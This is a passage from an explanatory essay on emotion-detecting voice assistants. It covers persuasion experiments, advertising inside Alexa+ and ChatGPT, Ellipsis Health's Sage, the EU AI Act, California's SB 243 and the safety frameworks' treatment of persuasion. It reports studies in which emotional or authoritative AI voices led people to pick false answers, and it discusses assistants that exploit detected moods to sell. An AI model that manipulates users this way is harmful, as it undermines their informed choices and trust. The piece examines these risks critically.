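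In one part of the question-answering task, the researchers wanted people to pick a false answer. With the emotional voice, 81.8% picked it, compared with 27.2% with the neutral voice.

This is an enormous effect, but it probably overstates the power of emotion. The authoritative voice did almost as well, raising the share from 22.7% to 77.3%, while the friendly voice raised it only from 34.8% to 55.9%. If a stern voice works about as well as an emotional one, the voices may just have drawn attention to a particular answer. The sample was also small. The largest reported increase, of more than 2,000% in how often shoppers chose a product, started from 2.9%, or about one person.

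The effect was much smaller when the voice urged people to buy something. The normal emotional voice raised their intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, while the exaggerated version barely raised it. The urgent voice raised it slightly at normal strength but lowered it when exaggerated. One participant said that a friendly voice "just feels fake" when it goes too far.

A warm voice could also backfire at normal strength if it didn't suit the task. When the researchers wanted people to believe false information, the friendly voice reduced their trust from 4.91 to 4.42. One participant said that overly friendly voices sounded like sales pitches. A company that uses a caring voice to sell things therefore has to avoid giving that impression. Emotion detection might help, because a machine that detected irritation could respond by sounding less enthusiastic.

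But Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because they prepared the voices in advance and did not adapt them to anyone's mood. The chatbots in Hackenburg's experiments could respond to feelings that people typed, but the researchers did not measure how much this helped. None of these experiments compared a machine that adapts its appeal to the mood in someone's voice with one that makes the same appeal regardless, so they leave the last step in Shulevitz's argument untested.

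The detector's accuracy would also limit what a company could gain. In the earlier example, the software correctly classifies 70% of sad remarks and 70% of the others, and one remark in ten is sad. If a sales pitch works on 20% of sad people and 10% of everyone else, a company that pitched to everyone would succeed 11% of the time. If it pitched only when the software detected sadness, it would succeed about 12% of the time, because most of the people it approached would not be sad. With a perfect detector, it would succeed 20% of the time.

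## What do companies do with this technology, and what limits them?

Amazon and OpenAI now sell ads inside conversations with their assistants, and both have presented assistants that respond to a user's tone of voice. But neither company lists mood among the signals it uses to choose ads. The start-ups in Shulevitz's story have taken their technology into cars, market research and healthcare.

### Affectiva and Ellipsis Health

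Smart Eye, a Swedish company whose cameras track drivers' eyes, bought Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million. Smart Eye (2021) presented the deal mainly as a way to make roads safer. The company also gained a profitable ad-testing business, which it said 70% of the world's largest advertisers used. Affectiva's software analyzes people's reactions as they watch an ad. This uses emotion detection to sell products, but less directly than Shulevitz feared, because the advertiser learns which ad works on test viewers and then shows it to everyone, whatever their mood. Affectiva has since renewed its partnership with the market research company Kantar for another three years.

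Voice has become less prominent in Affectiva's sales material. Smart Eye's *Welcome to the World of Affectiva's Emotion Sensing AI* (2025), a trade-show brochure, describes software that detects nine emotional states from the face. For cars, Smart Eye prioritizes safety. Smart Eye (2026) highlights a system, launched in June 2025, that detects drunk drivers. The company's latest order, described in *Smart Eye Secures World's First Under-Display Camera DMS Design Wins* (2026), is for a driver-monitoring camera behind the dashboard display.

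Taniya Mishra imagined ranting to a car after work. Smart Eye demonstrated a system for this at a Las Vegas trade show in 2024. It combines a car's sensors with a large language model so that the car can respond to the driver's emotions. AutoTechInsight's *Emotion in motion* calls the system a concept.

The Ellipsis Health software that Elizabeth Shriberg described to Shulevitz would listen during a checkup and alert the doctor. The company's current product, Sage, talks to patients itself. According to ImpactAlpha's *Ellipsis Health raises $45 million for “emotionally intelligent” AI healthcare*, Ellipsis built Sage with data from millions of clinical calls and says Sage can adjust its tone and approach to a patient's emotional state. That would combine the two abilities that worried Shulevitz, detecting feeling and performing it. But the claim is the company's own, and most of the models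 that Michael and colleagues tested on similar calls did poorly.

Sage supports patients with complex needs, who account for most healthcare costs. Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager* reports that Sage's backers include the investment arm of CVS Health, and HealthEdge (2026) is integrating Sage into software that health plans use to manage members' care. Patients may well benefit from a long, attentive call that no nurse has time to make. But the health plan pays for the call and has an interest in spending less. The plan saves money when Sage talks a patient out of going to the emergency room, but the patient benefits only if the trip was unnecessary.

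### From a patent to Alexa+

In October 2018, within weeks of Shulevitz's story, Amazon received a patent on a speaker that estimates how its user feels. The first claim of *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users* describes a device that records someone talking and detects that other people are in the room. One algorithm detects that the person has a sore throat, and another detects that they are excited. The device sends the recording to a server with a tag for each finding. The server selects audio whose targeting criteria include a sore throat, excitement and a group of listeners.

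That audio could be an advertisement. MacSurfer's *Alexa Wants to Know How You’re Feeling Today* quotes the patent's reference to "audio advertisements or promotions". *Amazon Files for Patent to Detect User Illness and Emotional State* recounts the best-known example, in which a user coughs while telling Alexa she is hungry. Alexa suggests a recipe for chicken soup and, when she declines, offers to order cough drops with one-hour delivery.

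A patent lets a company stop others from using an invention, but it isn't evidence that the company has built it. Rohit Prasad, the Alexa scientist whom Shulevitz interviewed, told VentureBeat that his team was starting with detecting frustration, and that even this was hard to do from a microphone across the room.

Amazon sold one product that judged emotion from voices, the Halo wristband, which it announced in 2020. The band's Tone feature scored the wearer's voice for energy and positivity. EPIC's *Amazon Claims ‘Halo’ Device Will Monitor User’s Voice for ‘Emotional Well-Being’* (2020) quotes the company as saying this would help customers "better understand how they may sound to others". That claim was more careful than most in this field because it concerned how people sound, not how they feel. Amazon left the microphone out of its next band, the Halo View, but Mozilla's *Amazon Halo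 View* (2022) notes that users could still analyze their tone through a phone. Amazon ended the Halo program in 2023.

The idea returned with Alexa+, which Amazon built on large language models and introduced in February 2025. Engadget's *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant* reported from the launch that Alexa+ could detect tone and mood and respond accordingly. Silicon Republic's *‘Alexa, what’s the new update?’* reports that Panos Panay, the executive in charge, told the audience that Alexa had noticed his nerves and was "trying to calm me". An impressed early tester wrote in Creative Strategies' *Alexa+ Early Access* that it detected and mirrored the user's tone.

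Amazon's own product page for Alexa+ (Amazon, 2025; updated July 2026) does not mention detecting anyone's mood. It compares talking to Alexa+ to talking with "an insightful friend" and lists four personality styles (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy) from which the user picks. The evidence that Alexa+ detects moods in people's homes is therefore thin, mostly a stage demonstration and a tester's impression.

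Its rivals have made similar announcements. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it showed the model responding to a speaker's breathing and tone. In 2025 Google offered developers a Gemini option called "affective dialog", which adapts the model's replies to how the user sounds. Both companies presented this as a way to make conversation more natural.

### Advertising in the conversation

Shulevitz suspected that assistants were there to sell things, and Amazon now says so openly. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) tells advertisers that their messages can appear in "natural dialogue" with Alexa+ when they suit the customer's conversation and intent. Amazon automatically enrolls advertisers that already have sponsored-ad campaigns. Its separate shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, also carries ads and had more than 400 million users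 in a year, according to Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026).

On Echo Show devices, which have screens, a customer can now go from seeing an ad to paying without leaving the conversation. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks Alexa for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an ad for Papa Johns. Alexa uses the customer's topping preferences from past conversations and asks whether to order a large pepperoni for a relaxing night in. Charlotte Maines, an Amazon vice president, says these ads "close the gap between intent and action", which is what Adam Greenfield objected to in the Dash Button.

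Prasad's point about Alexa giving one answer has also become more relevant to sellers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that Fire TV users choose the assistant's top result 40% more often with Alexa+. Better recommendations may explain some of this, but the top position is still worth more to an advertiser if people look past it less often.

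OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation and helps choose the ad. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system uses the current chat and, if the user has personalization switched on, past chats and memory. Advertisers cannot see the chats or change ChatGPT's answers, and the ads appear separately with a label.

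This separation protects users from an assistant that slips a sales pitch into its advice. It is weaker in a format that OpenAI started testing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad talk to an agent that a business sponsors, so the conversation itself is the advertisement.

Neither Amazon nor OpenAI lists tone of voice or detected mood when describing how it targets ads. No major assistant is publicly known to use the mood it detects in a user's voice to sell things. But "context" and "intent" are broad terms, and a user who says "I'm miserable, what should I eat?" has put their mood into words.

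OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, keeps ads out of "certain conversations" that involve grief, loneliness, relationship distress or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. To follow this rule, OpenAI has to detect the same vulnerability that a manipulative seller would look for. The same detector could also be used to exploit users, so the protection depends on how OpenAI chooses to use the result.

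### The case for a ban

Joseph Turow, a professor of communication at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Voice Catchers* (2021) that lawmakers should bar marketers from profiling people by their voices before the practice becomes normal. People can lie on a form or clear their browsing history, but they can't easily change how they sound. Turow also doubts that consent would protect them, because companies use convenience and low prices to get people used to being listened to, as Amazon and Google did by discounting their speakers. He is less troubled by companies using a voice to carry out a command or, with permission, to confirm someone's identity.

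Marketing executives told Turow they expected to use voice profiling within a decade or so. In an essay for The Conversation, he explains that it attracts them because their existing data is often out of date, several people may share a device, and customers lie. They hope voices will give them more reliable information. Research on speech emotion recognition suggests they will be disappointed, at least for now, but this doesn't defeat Turow's argument, because a company that wrongly decides a caller sounds desperate can still offer that caller a worse deal.

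Companies reply that the same technology can protect people. Detecting that a driver is drunk or drowsy could save lives, detecting signs of depression in a call could get someone treated sooner, and detecting a user's frustration could help an assistant correct its mistake. Turow's ban would allow most of these uses because it covers only marketing. The difficult cases are in customer service, where the same agent may calm an angry caller and then offer an upgrade. A workable ban would have to let the company use the caller's mood to calm them but not to sell the upgrade.

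### European law and a tub of ice cream

The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but less strictly than Turow would. In one hypothetical case, a shopping assistant detects sadness in a customer's voice and suggests ice cream.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which is data produced by technical processing of physical or behavioral characteristics. A voice can supply such data, so the assistant is covered. The definition would not apply if the customer typed "I've had an awful day" and got the same suggestion, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans confirm that it excludes detecting emotion in written text. This leaves a large gap, since words often reveal a speaker's feelings better than tone does. The definition also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue,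 so Amazon's cough drop suggestion is probably exempt.

Four parts of the Act could apply to the assistant:

- **The ban on manipulation.** The Act forbids subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to do something they would not otherwise have done, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A tub of ice cream is very unlikely to qualify. An assistant that worked every night on someone with an eating disorder might. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but ordinary sadness is none of these.
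- **The ban on emotion recognition.** This covers only workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The Commission's guidelines say that a call center may not track its employees' anger by voice but may track its customers'. The shopper therefore gets less protection than the clerk.
- **The duty to inform.** A company that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The customer should therefore learn that the assistant analyzes emotion, though the Act does not require it to add "I suggested this because you sounded sad."
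- **The rules for high-risk systems.** Emotion recognition that the Act allows is on its list of high-risk uses, so developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

The two bans have applied since February 2025 and the duty to inform since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emotion recognition, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. For now, a European company could sell the ice cream as long as it disclosed the emotion recognition and complied with other laws, such as those on privacy.

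### Companion chatbots in California

The United States has no federal equivalent. The most relevant state law is California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. Operators also need a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break and tell them again that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

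SB 243 exempts stand-alone smart speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship across conversations nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. The old Alexa fits that description fairly well, but an assistant that remembers past conversations and behaves like "an insightful friend" may not. Amazon's marketing could therefore weaken its claim to the exemption. Even if the law covered Alexa+, it would not stop Amazon from detecting sadness or suggesting ice cream. The law treats attachment mainly as a danger to people who are young, suicidal or confused about what they are talking to, but Shulevitz found her Google Assistant comforting even though she knew it was software.

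### Persuasion as a safety risk

AI developers also have policies for their models' most dangerous abilities, but they disagree about whether persuasion is one of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what safeguards a powerful model needs, originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness a medium risk in text and a low risk in speech, where its audio clips and conversations changed opinions less than human ones did.

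In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its framework. It now reserves the framework for severe harms that are sudden or impossible to undo, and deals with persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. This is a defensible way to define a catastrophe, but it leaves out harm that builds up slowly across many conversations, which is the kind Shulevitz described. Such harm matters more when a product reaches as many people as OpenAI's, which reaches 1.2 billion a week according to *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

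Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's document. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for this ability before releasing it that November and concluded that it had not reached the framework's danger level.

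Neither Google DeepMind's framework nor OpenAI's would stop an assistant from selling ice cream to sad people. The harm is too small to meet Google DeepMind's threshold, and OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its framework. OpenAI's advertising policy of November 2026 comes closer to Shulevitz's concern because it mentions loneliness and emotional dependence, but it applies only to OpenAI, which can change it at any time.
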